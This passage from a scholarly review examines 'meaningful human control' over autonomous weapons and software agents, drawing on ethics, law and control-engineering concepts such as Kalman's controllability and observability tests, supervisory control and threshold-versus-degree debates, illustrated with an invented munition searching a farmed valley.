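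People who use a "will-offloading" system let it make the judgements they were supposed to make. Wood's main example is decision-support software that recommends targets, because automation bias can lead its users to approve whatever it proposes. An officer who approves every strike could therefore have less control than a commander who planned an attack carefully, launched an autonomous weapon and did not monitor it afterwards. This reverses the usual ranking, in which weapons with a human in the loop are under the most control.

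Wood considers the objection that the two cases are alike, since officers also set the parameters of the software that recommends targets. Wood replies that users of an autonomous weapon must think through the whole engagement in advance, knowing that the weapon will soon be beyond their control. But they can fail to do so, and a commander who launches the munition with its factory settings has handed over nearly as much judgement as an officer who approves recommendations by reflex. Wood allows that good design and training can keep users of decision-support software from handing over their judgement. It therefore seems better to apply the distinction to ways of using a system than to kinds of system.

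Wood also counts a weapon as under meaningful human control when it hits a bulldozer by mistake, if the soldier knew this might happen, took some precautions and launched it anyway. Wood compares this to throwing a grenade into a building from which enemies are firing, when civilians may be inside too. As with the gun fired blindly into the air, people can control their tools without controlling the outcomes. This is true of grenades, but it means that a weapon can be under control in Wood's sense even if nobody controls whom it kills.

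### Whether control over each attack is a ban in disguise

Wood accuses Article 36, Human Rights Watch and others of using the idea of control to rule out autonomous weapons altogether. The argument is short:

1. An autonomous weapon attacks without further human intervention.
2. If humans must control each individual attack while it happens, no weapon used in that way can meet the requirement.
3. So to make such control a condition of permissible use is to ban autonomous weapons.

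Wood adds that the requirement would also catch many missile defense systems, which few people object to. It might even catch weapons that scatter several warheads, if each warhead counted as a separate attack.

The charge has some merit. Lieber Institute's *How Meaningful is "Meaningful Human Control" in LAWS Regulation?* also observes that the phrase sometimes works as a prohibition on fully autonomous weapons. But Wood notes that Human Rights Watch said openly in 2016 that only a ban could guarantee control over individual attacks, so "in disguise" hardly fits its position.

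The opponents' best answer to this charge was published before the charge was made. In *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, Roff and Moyes (2016) accept that one attack can involve several uses of force against several targets, so a weapon with many warheads doesn't automatically break their rule against going from one attack to the next without a human order. But they insist on a human legal judgement at the lowest level of command where the law requires one, so a general's approval of a month-long campaign isn't enough. Like Article 36, they fear that autonomy will broaden what counts as an "attack".

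Roff wrote for the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law in 2024 that meaningful human control concerned processes and rules that humans create and govern, and had never meant direct physical control. Wood quotes the remark to support the policy loop.

The two sides are closer than the charge suggests, because Wood also says that an "attack" in law can be a larger operation and that responsible use needs narrow limits on place and time. They disagree about how much one order may cover. An hour's search for one column of tanks in one valley might be a single attack, and a week's search across a province surely isn't, but neither side offers a measure for the cases in between.

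Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) doubt that one standard can fit every weapon. They think milder forms of control may be enough for some defensive systems and very limited settings, but consider it deeply problematic to deploy a weapon among civilians and leave it unrestrained afterwards. The valley is one of the harder cases because farmers live there.

### Directives written in advance

Devitt (2023), in *Meaningful Human Command*, proposes a document to record the decisions people make before launch. Devitt calls it an "advance control directive" and models it on the documents in which patients state what treatment they would want if they could no longer decide for themselves. It would describe:

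- the weapon and its weaknesses;
- the terrain and weather in which it may operate;
- the missions that the commander authorises;
- the commander's goals and attitude to risk;
- who is responsible for each function;
- the records the weapon must keep.

Before signing, the commander would work through simulations with lawyers, engineers and other specialists. They would slow down simulations of fast systems and speed up those of slow ones so that people could follow each decision. They would also consider what the system should not do, and when doing nothing would be wrong. For example, they might discuss whether an unmanned vessel should help a stranded ship nearby if this would reveal its position.

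If doctors mislead a patient, the patient's consent may not be valid. Devitt argues that, by the same reasoning, a commander who receives only part of the relevant information has not freely authorised what the weapon then does.

The comparison with advance care directives also gives reason for caution. These directives emerged in the 1970s to help people refuse unwanted treatment near the end of life. Devitt reports extensive evidence that they have not been linked to the outcomes that matter. Patients' conditions change quickly, and it is very hard to discuss every possibility in advance. Devitt hopes machines will be easier to plan for because people can restrict them to a few functions, but notes that a machine can't change its mind about the agreement.

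A doctor or relative reading a medical directive at the bedside can ask whether the patient meant it to cover the situation, but nobody can ask this about a munition's instructions while it is in flight. The munition may follow its instructions more faithfully than a hospital would, including any that were mistakes.

A commander can also follow the procedure without thinking about today's valley, for example by signing last month's directive without rereading it. An article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) argues that people can have all the means of control without using them, and that following a checklist or having a kill-switch "that you'll never touch" doesn't amount to control. Devitt similarly worries about box-ticking.

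### An agenda for a software agent

Baum and colleagues propose something similar, which they call a "normative agenda", for software agents like the one that handles a researcher's correspondence, not for weapons. That agent deals with dozens of items an hour, so reviewing each one would defeat the purpose of having it. Instead, the researcher writes an agenda with four kinds of content, to which a rough equivalent for the munition is easy to add:

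- **Purposes**: the agent sorts messages and arranges meetings; the munition stops the tanks.
- **Boundaries**: the agent may not use certain data or contact certain people; the munition may not leave the valley.
- **Considerations**: the agent takes account of the researcher's duty to her students; the munition would have to take account of the farmers' safety.
- **Triggers for handing back to a human**: the agent asks when it is uncertain or the stakes are high; the munition would ask when a vehicle only partly matched its profile.

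The agenda improves with use. In one example from Baum and colleagues, the agent has a good reason for each meeting it declines, but after a week the researcher finds that it has mostly been turning away students. She would never have endorsed this pattern, so she revises the agenda. A commander could likewise study an hour's strikes and change the settings before the next launch, but couldn't undo a strike the way the researcher can usually reschedule a declined meeting. Baum and colleagues also suggest simulated runs, but these would help only with problems that the simulation included.

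The triggers are a greater difficulty. Baum and colleagues intend the agenda to work alongside human intervention, and the triggers specify when an agent must call for it. A munition without a radio link can't make that call, so the most it can do is hold fire. They also say that people should postpone using a high-risk agent if developers can't yet meet the conditions for overseeing it in this way. If the same standard applied to weapons, operators would probably have to delay launching the simplest version of the munition while there were farmers in the valley.

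### Plans that stay open, and Ulysses at the mast

In the 1980s, the philosopher Michael Bratman developed an influential account of how people plan what to do later. On this account, an intention differs from a strong desire because it settles what the person will do. Someone who decides on Monday to drive to the coast on Saturday stops wondering whether to go and starts working out the route. The plan leaves some details for later. It is also fairly stable, since there would be little point in deciding if they reconsidered every hour. But a sensible person would reconsider if the coast road flooded on Friday.

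A launched munition has the stability of a plan but not its openness. A commander who learns after launch that the harvest has started can give up the intention to attack, but the munition will continue to follow its settings. It also cannot fill in missing details as a subordinate would. Devitt points out that orders to people leave room for interpretation, while a directive for a machine would have to spell out many more options. Too much detail can be dangerous even in orders to people. Devitt gives the example of a detailed, phased plan that nearly led British forces to disaster at Goose Green in the Falklands War.

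Still, making a plan hard to change sometimes helps. In Homer's *Odyssey*, Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths. He has his crew block their ears with wax and tie him to the mast, and orders them to tie him tighter if he begs for release. He can't act on his wishes while tied up, but he seems to have more control over the voyage than he would with his hands free.

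This works because Ulysses knows in advance that any wish to follow the song will be a mistake, and because his crew can untie him once they have passed the island. Sailors who set their ship's gun to fire automatically at missiles can justify this similarly, since they expect to judge better beforehand than in the few seconds they would have during an attack. The commander in the valley has reason to expect his later judgment to be better, since a wish to call off the attack after fifty minutes would probably come from better information, such as a report that farmers were out. Ulysses also tied up himself, whereas the farmers and tank crews are the ones mainly in danger if the commander can't change the plan.

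The comparison suggests that commanders should lock some settings before launch and leave others open. A commander who has just lost soldiers might be tempted to widen the target profile or extend the search into the village, so it could be wise to make these changes impossible after launch. Calling off the attack doesn't raise the same worry, although an enemy might fake the abort signal.

### A surrender after launch

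The valley's boundaries and the target profile don't protect a crew that surrenders after launch in a way the munition can't detect. The time limit can help by ending the search. If the munition searches for an hour and the crew is equally likely to surrender at any moment in that hour, the search will continue for an average of 30 minutes after the surrender, and the munition may attack the crew during that time.

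If the commander instead sends ten munitions one after another, each for six minutes, an average of only three minutes of searching will remain when a crew surrenders, provided that someone is watching the valley and the commander then stops launching. People can consider a surrender during one flight before they order the next. This also brings Wood's approach closer to Roff and Moyes's, because each launch needs a new human order.

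The commander could also plan for surrender. The army could announce by radio that the munition would spare any tank that stopped and switched off its engine, which would give crews a way to surrender that the munition's sensors could detect. But some crews wouldn't hear the announcement, and the law also protects those who surrender in other recognised ways. Crews who didn't intend to surrender could also switch off their engines, wait until the hour was over and drive on.

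For a crew whose surrender the munition can't detect, shorter searches only reduce the risk of an attack.

### Reasons that change with the context

Commanders can foresee that crews may surrender, but other reasons are harder to plan for, because a fact that counts against an attack in one situation can count in favour of it in another. The philosopher Jonathan Dancy has defended this idea, and Baum and colleagues adopt it as a working assumption. In their example, the software agent may normally decline requests from journalists, but not when the journalist is one of the researcher's long-standing collaborators.

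In the valley, the commander might forbid strikes within 200 metres of a farmhouse to protect the family inside. Normally, a tank's closeness to the house is a reason to hold fire. But if the tank is shelling the house, its closeness makes stopping it more urgent, and the rule protects the tank instead of the family. The commander could add an exception for tanks that are firing at the house, but the strike itself might kill the family, so that exception would need further exceptions.

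Baum and colleagues conclude that no closed list of rules can capture reasons like these, and that an agenda should contain defaults that other considerations can override. A strict rule may still be the best choice for a simple munition. If tanks rarely shell farmhouses, the 200-metre rule could save many more families than it endangers, and a more flexible rule would give the munition more ways to go wrong. The problem is also much smaller over open sea, where fewer facts are likely to change what an approaching missile means.

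### The freedom not to fire

In *Programmed to Obey*, Shany and Shereshevsky (2025) argue that even if a commander could write perfect rules, they would not be enough, because people must be free to hold back when an attack would be lawful. They point out that the law of war permits soldiers to attack legitimate targets but never obliges them to.

One example is a story that the philosopher Michael Walzer made famous, from George Orwell's memoir of the Spanish Civil War. An enemy soldier jumped out of a trench and ran along the top of it, half-dressed and holding up his trousers with both hands. Orwell was allowed to shoot him but didn't, partly because the man no longer seemed like a "Fascist" and looked like a fellow creature. A weapon that attacked everything its rules permitted would have shot him.

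Shany and Shereshevsky define meaningful human control as an operator's ability to intervene during an engagement, so limits set before launch can't provide it. They argue that a human choice during the engagement keeps the outcome open for both the attacker and the person under attack, and they regard this as part of human dignity.

Wood could reply that the commander also has a choice, but makes it before launch. The commander can decide not to launch, or set narrower limits than the law requires, for example by sparing tanks driving away from the front. This partly answers another of Shany and Shereshevsky's concerns, that autonomous weapons could attack every lawful target all the time. It doesn't help in a case like Orwell's, because no commander would think to write a rule in advance for a soldier holding up his trousers.

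The appeal to an open outcome is less convincing. A munition that spared one tank in twenty at random would give its targets some reason to hope, but nobody would have chosen to spare them. The valuable part of Orwell's story seems to be that he saw the man and decided because of what he saw. A gun crew firing at a distant map reference can't do that either, although a human fires every shell. If this is what matters, someone has to be able to see the target, and having a human in the loop isn't enough.

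Shany and Shereshevsky accept that their argument might have to give way if autonomous weapons greatly reduced the harm done in war. They also say that it would lose some force if engineers built weapons that held back as people sometimes do, though this restraint would itself be programmed. The case for sparing a crew that has surrendered is stronger than the case for sparing Orwell's runner, because the law forbids attacking soldiers who have clearly surrendered but left Orwell free to shoot.

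## Controllability, observability and feedback in engineering

Nobody can steer the simplest version of the munition in the valley after launch, but engineers would still call its flight controlled because its computer keeps correcting its course. *Feedback Systems* (Åström and Murray, 2008), a widely used textbook, defines control as "the use of algorithms and feedback in engineered systems", a definition that doesn't mention people. But engineers have exact tests for some of what they mean by control, which diplomats and philosophers usually lack, so it is worth asking how much of the moral idea of control those tests cover.

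### Open and closed loops

Control engineers describe a machine by its inputs, outputs and state. Inputs are things a controller can change directly, such as the position of a car's accelerator. Outputs are things that sensors measure, such as the car's speed. The state is the smallest set of current numbers needed to predict what the machine will do next, given its future inputs. For a vehicle on a straight track, the state is its position and velocity, and the prediction doesn't depend on how it got there.

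In open-loop control, the inputs follow a plan that doesn't depend on the outputs. In closed-loop control, a controller uses the outputs to choose the inputs, which engineers call feedback. A standard example is the thermostat, which Wood used to argue against the tracking condition. It measures the temperature, compares it with the setting and turns on the heating if the room is too cold.

Suppose the vehicle has to travel 100 metres and stop. An open-loop plan is to accelerate at 1 m/s² for 10 seconds and then brake at the same rate for 10 seconds. This works on flat ground. But if a slight uphill slope reduces the acceleration by 0.05 m/s² throughout, the vehicle will be 10 metres short after 20 seconds and rolling backwards. A closed-loop controller could instead continually set the acceleration (in m/s²) to 0.04 times the distance left in metres, minus 0.4 times the velocity in m/s.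 On the same slope, the vehicle would come to rest only 1.25 metres short, even though the controller's formula doesn't include the slope. Adding a correction that grows for as long as an error remains would remove the last 1.25 metres.

Åström and Murray warn that feedback can make a machine unstable and let sensor noise affect its behaviour. In war, it also gives the enemy something to attack, since false sensor readings can divert a guided weapon but not an ordinary artillery shell.

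A munition's flight can be closed-loop for its computer and open-loop for its commander. The computer constantly adjusts the munition's course in response to its sensors, but all of the commander's inputs come before launch.

### Kalman's two tests

In 1960, the engineer Rudolf Kalman, in *On the General Theory of Control Systems*, asked how much information a given type of control requires and which properties of a machine limit how far anyone can control it. Two definitions from that paper became basic to the field:

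- A system is controllable if some series of inputs could take it from any state to any desired state in a finite time. (This is how Gilbert (1963) summarises Kalman's definition.)
- A system is observable if someone could work out its state from its outputs over a finite time.

For linear systems, in which each rate of change is a weighted sum of the state variables and inputs, there are simple tests for both. If *x* is the state, *u* the input and *y* the output, then:

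d*x*/d*t* = A*x* + B*u*

*y* = C*x*

The matrix A describes how the state changes by itself, B how the input affects it, and C what the sensors measure. Suppose the state has *n* variables. The system is controllable if and only if the matrix with columns B, AB, and so on up to Aⁿ⁻¹B has rank *n*, meaning that *n* of its columns are linearly independent. It is observable if and only if the matrix with rows C, CA, and so on up to CAⁿ⁻¹ has rank *n*.

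The vehicle's state is its position and velocity, and its input is acceleration. The rows of A are (0, 1) and (0, 0), because position changes at a rate equal to the velocity, and velocity doesn't change by itself. B is the column (0, 1), because acceleration directly changes only the velocity. AB is the column (1, 0), because acceleration also changes the position through the velocity. The columns B and AB are independent, so the rank is 2 and the vehicle is controllable. Kalman also proved that a controllable system of this kind needs at most *n* steps of constant input to reach its target, and the plan for the 100 metres used two.

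Whether the vehicle is observable depends on its sensor. If the sensor measures position, C is the row (1, 0) and CA is (0, 1), so the rank is 2. A computer can work out the velocity from how fast the position changes. If the sensor measures only velocity, C is (0, 1) and CA is (0, 0), so the rank is 1. A perfect record of the vehicle's velocity shows how far it has travelled but not where it started. A controller with only this record could hold a steady speed, but if its initial position estimate was five metres out, the vehicle would stop five metres from the mark.

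Passing these tests may mean little in practice. Kalman notes that a controllable system can reach its target in an arbitrarily short time if nothing limits the inputs. No real engine could do this. An operator with eight seconds to abort a strike needs to know what the weapon can do in that time, which the rank doesn't show.

### A fact that no input changes and no sensor measures

Suppose there are people at the 100-metre mark, and we add a third state variable that is 1 if they are civilians and 0 if not. No input changes this variable and no sensor measures it, so A gains a row and a column of zeros, and B and C each gain a zero. The vehicle is unchanged, but it now fails both tests.

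| Variables in the model | What the sensors measure | Controllability rank | Observability rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position, velocity | Position | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| Position, velocity | Velocity | 2 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| Position, velocity, civilian status | Position | 2 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| Position, velocity, civilian status | Position, civilian status | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

Kalman (1963), in *Mathematical Description of Linear Dynamical Systems*, showed that any linear system divides into four parts, according to whether the inputs affect each part and whether that part affects the outputs. The civilian variable is in the part that Friedland, in *Controllability and Observability*, describes as "unaffected by the input; invisible in the output". Position and velocity are in the part that is both controllable and observable, so a computer can still steer the vehicle.

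Kalman also proved that experiments with inputs and outputs can identify only the part of a system that is both controllable and observable. A thousand test runs towards civilians would therefore produce the same data as a thousand towards soldiers. Kalman's method finds the smallest model that reproduces such data, and in this case that model has no variable for civilians.

A perfect sensor for civilian status would make the system observable. It still wouldn't be controllable, but that is no defect, since nobody needs a weapon that can change whether people are civilians. What matters is whether the vehicle would stop short if they were. The controller described above would drive to the mark anyway, because its formula uses only distance and velocity. Engineers would have to add a rule, for example that the vehicle returns to its starting point if the variable is 1. (A real sensor would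 also measure only a proxy feature, not civilian status itself.)

### Comparing the engineering and moral notions

Controllability resembles causal control, because both depend on whether different inputs would lead to different outcomes. It is more demanding in one way, since a controllable vehicle must be able to reach any point on its track, whereas Himmelreich's commander only has to settle whether one outcome occurs. But controllability is a property of the machine and doesn't require that any particular person can supply the inputs. The munition could be controllable by its own computer even if the commander could no longer send it any inputs. With a radio link, it would be as controllable by a hacker who took over the link as by its rightful operator.

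Observability is similar to epistemic control, but it concerns what someone could work out in principle, given a correct model and enough time. Epistemic control requires a person to know enough when it matters. The Iranian airliner's climb was observable from the USS *Vincennes*, but the crew didn't take it into account. A commander can also know things that no sensor on the weapon measures, for example that a fence is keeping civilians out.

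Observability is useful for the recogniser that goes on learning over the valley. Its false-alarm rate is part of the munition's state, because it affects what the munition will strike. People can't work out that rate if the munition sends back only its position, but they can estimate it if the munition sends a picture of every vehicle it flags. Such a recogniser isn't linear, so the rank tests don't apply directly, but engineers can still ask which parts of its state the data would reveal.

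The reference signal is the closest engineering notion to the user's aims. It is the value the controller steers towards, such as the thermostat's setting or the 100-metre mark. It can express an immediate intention well, but a plan like "stop the tanks without harming the farmers" is harder to express because someone has to turn it into numbers first.

This theory has no measure of whether the goal is right. Engineers measure error as the difference between the output and the reference. If someone enters 100 metres and there is a school at that distance, the vehicle can reach the school with an error of zero. More advanced methods have the same limitation. In Kalman's theory of optimal regulation, an engineer assigns weights to different errors and calculates the inputs that minimise the weighted total. If the system is controllable, a solution exists for any weights that penalise every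 error. The engineer could consider only the vehicle's accuracy and still get a solution that is optimal in this sense.

The theory also does not test whether the model contains the morally relevant facts. The vehicle passed both tests when the model left out the civilians and failed both when it included them, so an engineer could make the vehicle pass by leaving them out. Engineers have to decide whether civilians belong in the model before they can write down A, B and C, and that decision is partly moral.

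### Supervisory control

Some engineers studied the person who chooses the goals. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) examines how people direct partly automated underwater vehicles from a distance, an example of "supervisory control". *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (Sheridan and Hennessy, 1984), a workshop report for the US National Research Council, describes how people in such a system set the starting conditions for a computer, receive information from it and adjust it from time to time. The computer closes the control loop through its sensors and actuators.

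Roughly speaking, the computer in a car's cruise control runs a fast inner loop, adjusting the throttle many times a minute to hold a speed. The driver is in a slow outer loop, changing that speed once in a while.

Baum and colleagues list the five functions that Sheridan assigned to the supervisor. In the valley, the commander and operator would:

1. plan the attack;
2. "teach" the munition by entering its settings;
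3. monitor it in flight;
4. intervene if something goes wrong;
5. learn from the result before the next launch.

Without a radio link, supervisors can't monitor a flight or intervene in it. Baum and colleagues argue that even with a link, monitoring becomes less effective as automation increases, because people's attention drifts and they get used to anomalies. Supervisors therefore have to do more of their work before and after the flight.

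Sheridan and Hennessy conclude that supervisory systems "can never be completely closed", because the human must be able to set new subgoals. By this standard, the munition without a radio link is not under supervisory control in flight, since the commander can set a new subgoal only for the next launch. With back-to-back six-minute flights, the commander could do so ten times an hour.

Supervisory control therefore includes a person who can change the goal, which Kalman's theory leaves out, but it doesn't provide a way to tell whether the new goal is better. Sheridan and Hennessy also warn that these systems are vulnerable to mistakes in the human decisions they depend on. According to Baum and colleagues, Sheridan's framework was built for physical systems in which people can clearly establish what is true. It is harder to establish whether a tank crew has surrendered than how deep a submarine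 is.

### Four properties for designers

More recently, Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti, van den Hoven and colleagues (2021) tried to bring the moral conditions directly into engineering. In *Meaningful human control*, they propose four properties that designers can aim for to satisfy the tracking and tracing conditions. Their own examples are self-driving cars and software that screens job applicants. The examples in the table are invented.

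| Property | What it might mean in the valley |
|---|---|
| The system has an explicit moral operating domain, and the machine stays within it | The munition searches only where and when no farmers are out |
| People and the machine have compatible representations of the system and its surroundings | The commander knows that harvesters match the target profile, and the munition's map shows the farms |
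| People have the ability and authority to act on their responsibility | The operator can recognise a surrender, may abort without asking and has a working link |
| Explicit links connect the machine's actions to people who are aware of their moral responsibility | A log shows who chose the profile, the area and the hour, and each of them knew what might follow |

The idea of an operating domain comes from self-driving cars, whose makers specify the roads and conditions in which the automation is designed to work. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues extend it from what a system can do to what it ought to do. A hammer can injure someone, for example, but people ought to use it on nails.

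They suggest keeping a machine within its domain with methods such as geofencing, which confines it to an area, and flight envelope protection, which stops pilots from commanding an aircraft beyond its limits. These methods work for boundaries that engineers can measure. They write that moral constraints are "arguably the most challenging to enforce", since people disagree about them and can't easily quantify them. They therefore want humans to decide when the system should leave its domain, and to be free to rule out using it at all.

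Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues also propose a way to find missing facts: designers would look for morally relevant reasons by reviewing earlier cases and holding interviews and workshops. If they asked farmers in the valley, they might learn that some harvest at night before rain. This seems a sensible way to find missing variables, though an army could rarely consult people in enemy territory, and interviews can't prove that nothing is still missing.

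The requirement about ability and authority is the easiest to check. It draws on a principle from earlier research on human-machine systems, under which nobody should have more responsibility than authority, or more authority than ability. An operator whose abort link has failed has the authority to stop the attack but not the ability. A manager who signs off on hiring software's recommendations without assessing the candidates has a similar problem. Militaries can test links, time operators and read their orders, so they could find many such mismatches before launching a weapon.

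Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues consider all four properties necessary but not sufficient, and say that they "do not immediately translate to concrete design guidelines". They also accept that people could knowingly use a system with all four properties for unethical ends. The properties help designers to ask whether the goal is right, but people still have to decide whether it is.

### Calvert's framework

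In *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, Calvert (2025) offers a general method based on nine principles, including tracking and tracing, involving a broad range of people in design, and redundancy (backups in case part of the system fails). Calvert, who works on traffic systems, ranks everyone who influences a machine by how close they are to its operation. The user and any remote supervisor are closest, followed by designers, manufacturers and trainers, and then by governments, regulators and society.

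Engineers applying the framework would first identify the parts of the system, the people who control it during use, and then the people who influence it from further away. They would trace how each person's decisions reach the machine, and finally consider how well the machine responds to human reasons. For the munition, the resulting diagram might show before launch that no line connects the engineer who knows about the harvesters to the commander who knows about the harvest.

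The framework has much less detail on tracking, the condition that the machine responds to the right reasons. Calvert acknowledges that tracking is "more difficult to capture" than tracing, and that people must define and validate the relevant reasons separately for each system. The technical design needed to make a machine respond to those reasons is outside the paper's scope. Calvert also describes earlier work on automated cars that scored how far the people involved could exert meaningful control, but the score measured only tracing. It seems easier to identify who can influence a machine than to specify what should change its behaviour.

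One of the nine principles also fits weapons badly. Calvert treats a machine's learning from experience, like better training for its user, as a way to increase human control. That may be reasonable for a car if its makers check what it has learned. But if the recogniser over the valley learned something nobody had tested, the commander would have less epistemic control, so users of the framework would need to distinguish tested from untested learning.

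### Whether moral demands are empty until someone can test them

Engineers could reply that they have at least produced something designers can use. Suppose a treaty requires weapons to "respond to moral reasons". A manufacturer can't build to that requirement, and an inspector can't fail a weapon for breaking it, until someone specifies what the weapon must do and in which conditions. Calvert quotes Merel Ekelhof's remark that "abstract concepts are of little use" if they ignore the setting in which people must apply them.

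Calvert reports that the engineer Mary Cummings proposes "meaningful human certification" instead of meaningful human control. Cummings argues that because people make mistakes, machines that perform a task better than humans should be certified to take it over. For offensive weapons, Jean-Paul Skeete suggests that a senior human make the strategic decision and a machine certified to outperform humans then engage the targets. But Skeete notes that nobody has settled how well such machines should perform, and that engineers lack established methods for detecting when the machines do something wrong or fail to do what they should.

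Certification can't entirely replace the moral question, because whether a machine is "better than humans" depends on what the tests measure. A machine might hit more tanks and fewer harvesters than soldiers do but never recognise a surrender. It would do better than soldiers if the tests measured only mistaken identity, but might do worse if they also included surrendering crews.

Still, the demand for testable requirements is reasonable, and people can often meet it. Amoroso and Tamburrini, for instance, propose "if-then" rules that link a weapon's mission, location and way of working to a required type of human control. One such rule might require a human to approve each strike if civilians could be in the search area. An inspector could check whether a weapon and its operating procedures followed that rule.

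Engineers could similarly turn "spare crews who surrender" into the requirement "break off the attack in all of 300 staged surrenders". If the munition passed and the trials were independent, testers could be 95% confident that it would fail to break off in fewer than about 1% of similar surrenders. This result would be much more informative than a promise that the munition respects moral reasons.

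But someone has to choose the 300 surrenders for the trials. If every crew in them raised their hands in daylight, the munition could pass and still kill a crew that surrendered at night or by radio. Engineers would rightly say they should add those cases, but they could notice the omission only because they already understood what it means to spare a surrendering crew. The moral demand has meaning before anyone turns it into a test, because people need it to judge whether the test is good.

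## Whether control is meaningful above a threshold or by degrees

Suppose a munition breaks off its attack in 290 of 300 staged surrenders. It clearly has some ability to spare a crew that surrenders, more than a munition that breaks off in 200 and less than one that breaks off in all 300. But the results alone don't show whether that ability is good enough for an army to use the weapon. Someone has to choose a minimum score, and people disagree about whether "meaningful" control means reaching such a minimum or just having a lot of control.

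### Three claims that people run together

Arguments about this often mix up three claims:

1. Control comes in degrees.
2. There is a minimum amount of control below which using force is impermissible.
3. The minimum varies with the context.

Control can vary by degrees and still be subject to a threshold, and that threshold can depend on the situation, as drink-driving laws show. Alcohol reduces a driver's control of a vehicle gradually, but the law still sets a limit. In most of the United States, the limit is a blood alcohol level of 0.08% for ordinary drivers and 0.04% for people driving heavy lorries and other commercial vehicles.

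The claims are also independent. A general could accept that control comes in degrees but deny that there is any minimum, and be willing to give up any amount of control to save enough lives. Someone else could accept a minimum but want the same one for a ship's gun and the munition in the valley. A minimum doesn't even require degrees, since each strike either meets or fails a rule that a human must approve it.

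So it is no objection to a threshold that control is a matter of degree, or that the right amount depends on the situation.

### A threshold, a floor and a loss of control

Roff and Moyes accept all three claims, though they don't separate them. They write that people have mainly used "meaningful human control" to describe a necessary threshold. But the elements they list, such as predictable technology and accurate information, "enhance" control, and a weapon's users can have more or less of each. They set the threshold by requiring a "sufficient" amount of every element. What counts as a timely intervention, for example, could range from picoseconds to days, depending on the technology and its setting.

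They concede that sufficiency may be hard to specify, and call drawing the line a political choice because states with different interests will prefer different lines. That is realistic, but some lines are still better than others. A line that allowed someone to fire a weapon whenever a light bulb came on would contradict their premise about fire buttons.

The lawyer Rebecca Crootof is more comfortable with vagueness. In *A Meaningful Floor for "Meaningful Human Control"* (2016), she describes a spectrum from a well-informed person approving everything a weapon does to someone pressing a button whenever a light goes on. The wide grey area between them includes defences against cyberattacks that happen too fast for anyone to approve each response.

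Crootof argues that states can agree on a vague principle first and work out its content later. Two existing rules on new weapons work this way. One forbids weapons that are indiscriminate by nature, and the other those that cause unnecessary suffering. Both clearly rule out some weapons and leave room for honest disagreement about others. When campaigners argued that anti-personnel mines were already unlawful because they were indiscriminate, the United States replied that this wasn't true of mines that destroy or deactivate themselves.

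The "floor" in Crootof's title is the existing legal duties to distinguish civilians from lawful targets, avoid excessive harm to civilians and take feasible precautions, rather than a minimum amount of control. Crootof would reject any definition of control that increased the risk to soldiers and civilians. For instance, a commander might have to choose between a precision-guided munition and a bomber with a human pilot. The bomber keeps a person near the target, but the munition may endanger fewer bystanders because its accuracy reduces the force needed. A rule that favoured the bomber for the sake of control would fall below the floor.

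Crootof's floor is therefore more like an upper limit on how much control a rule may demand. A rule can still require a minimum level of control, as long as this doesn't lead to more deaths. If it did, Crootof would give up the extra control. Someone who thinks a human's freedom not to fire is valuable in itself might keep it, at least if it led to few additional deaths.

Miller (2025) starts from degrees. Since unpredictability reduces human control without necessarily ending it, the question for Miller is whether the loss is morally acceptable. The answer depends on:

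- whether the weapon can go on learning during its mission;
- how much force it carries, and how far it can travel;
- how good its sensor data are;
- how close civilians are.

A drone with a small payload might be acceptable over trenches that civilians left long ago. But Miller also sets a fixed limit by proposing to prohibit weapons that leave the human out of the loop altogether.

Miller also considers what is morally at stake, such as whether a country is fighting for its survival, but calls this factor more problematic. Miller suggests that human control might not be "meaningful" if it is morally unacceptable. If high stakes can make it acceptable, the same commander with the same drone, knowledge and abilities could have meaningful control in a desperate war but lack it in a minor one. It is clearer to say that the commander has the same amount of control in both wars but that the minimum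 required may differ. People can then debate openly whether an army's desperation should reduce farmers' protection.

### Fixed roles and varying levels

Amoroso and Tamburrini combine a fixed minimum with varying levels of control. They argue that human control over a weapon is meaningful only if people always fill three roles:

- As a "fail-safe actor", a person prevents a malfunctioning weapon from attacking civilians or causing excessive harm.
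- As an "accountability attractor", a person is in a position to bear criminal responsibility if the weapon breaks the law.
- As a "moral agency enactor", a person ensures that a moral agent, and not a machine, makes the decisions that affect people's lives and property.

The level of control needed to fill these roles depends on what the weapon is for, where it operates and how it works. The levels are adapted from Sharkey's five-level scale.

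| Level | What the human does | Where Amoroso and Tamburrini would allow it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Selects the target and starts the attack | Anywhere |
| 2 | Chooses among targets that a program suggests | Anywhere |
| 3 | Approves or rejects a target that a program selects | Against targets planned in advance, or against people and crewed vehicles where there are no civilians, as in some deserts |
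| 4 | Can abort an attack that a program starts | In defence against objects such as incoming missiles |
| 5 | Sets goals before launch and takes no further part | Almost nowhere |

Levels 1 and 2 are the default. A military could use a lower level of control only if states had agreed on an exception for that kind of weapon and use. The default matters because new weapons will appear that no treaty foresaw, and the strict rule would apply to them until states agreed otherwise.

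The exception at level 5 covers attacks limited so tightly in place and time that people can reliably trace the choice of targets to a human. Amoroso and Tamburrini say, for instance, that a commander who fires several missiles at a particular line of tanks has selected the targets, even if the missiles coordinate to avoid hitting the same tank. They are warier of the British Brimstone missile, which can search for targets inside a "kill box" that an operator marks out. An earlier version could only work autonomously, which did not fit the rules of engagement in Afghanistan, so in 2007 the Royal Air Force asked for a modification that let a human pick the target with a laser.

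The munition in the valley would fail this test. It searches for an hour, farmers live nearby, and its targets have crews, so it would need control closer to levels 1 and 2. Even in an empty desert, Amoroso and Tamburrini would want someone to approve each strike on a tank, because that person could check whether the crew had surrendered.

The scale's weakness is that it ranks arrangements by what the human is supposed to do. An operator at level 3 who approves every target by reflex may contribute less than an attentive operator at level 4. Because the level alone doesn't show that anyone is filling the three roles, Amoroso and Tamburrini respond with separate requirements for training and for software that explains its choices.

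### How twelve experts compared eight systems

Control might be measurable on a single scale if experts agreed about what increases or reduces it. Dutch and Australian researchers examined this in a 2025 study using the repertory grid, an interview technique from the 1950s that brings out the distinctions people make without giving them a list to choose from.

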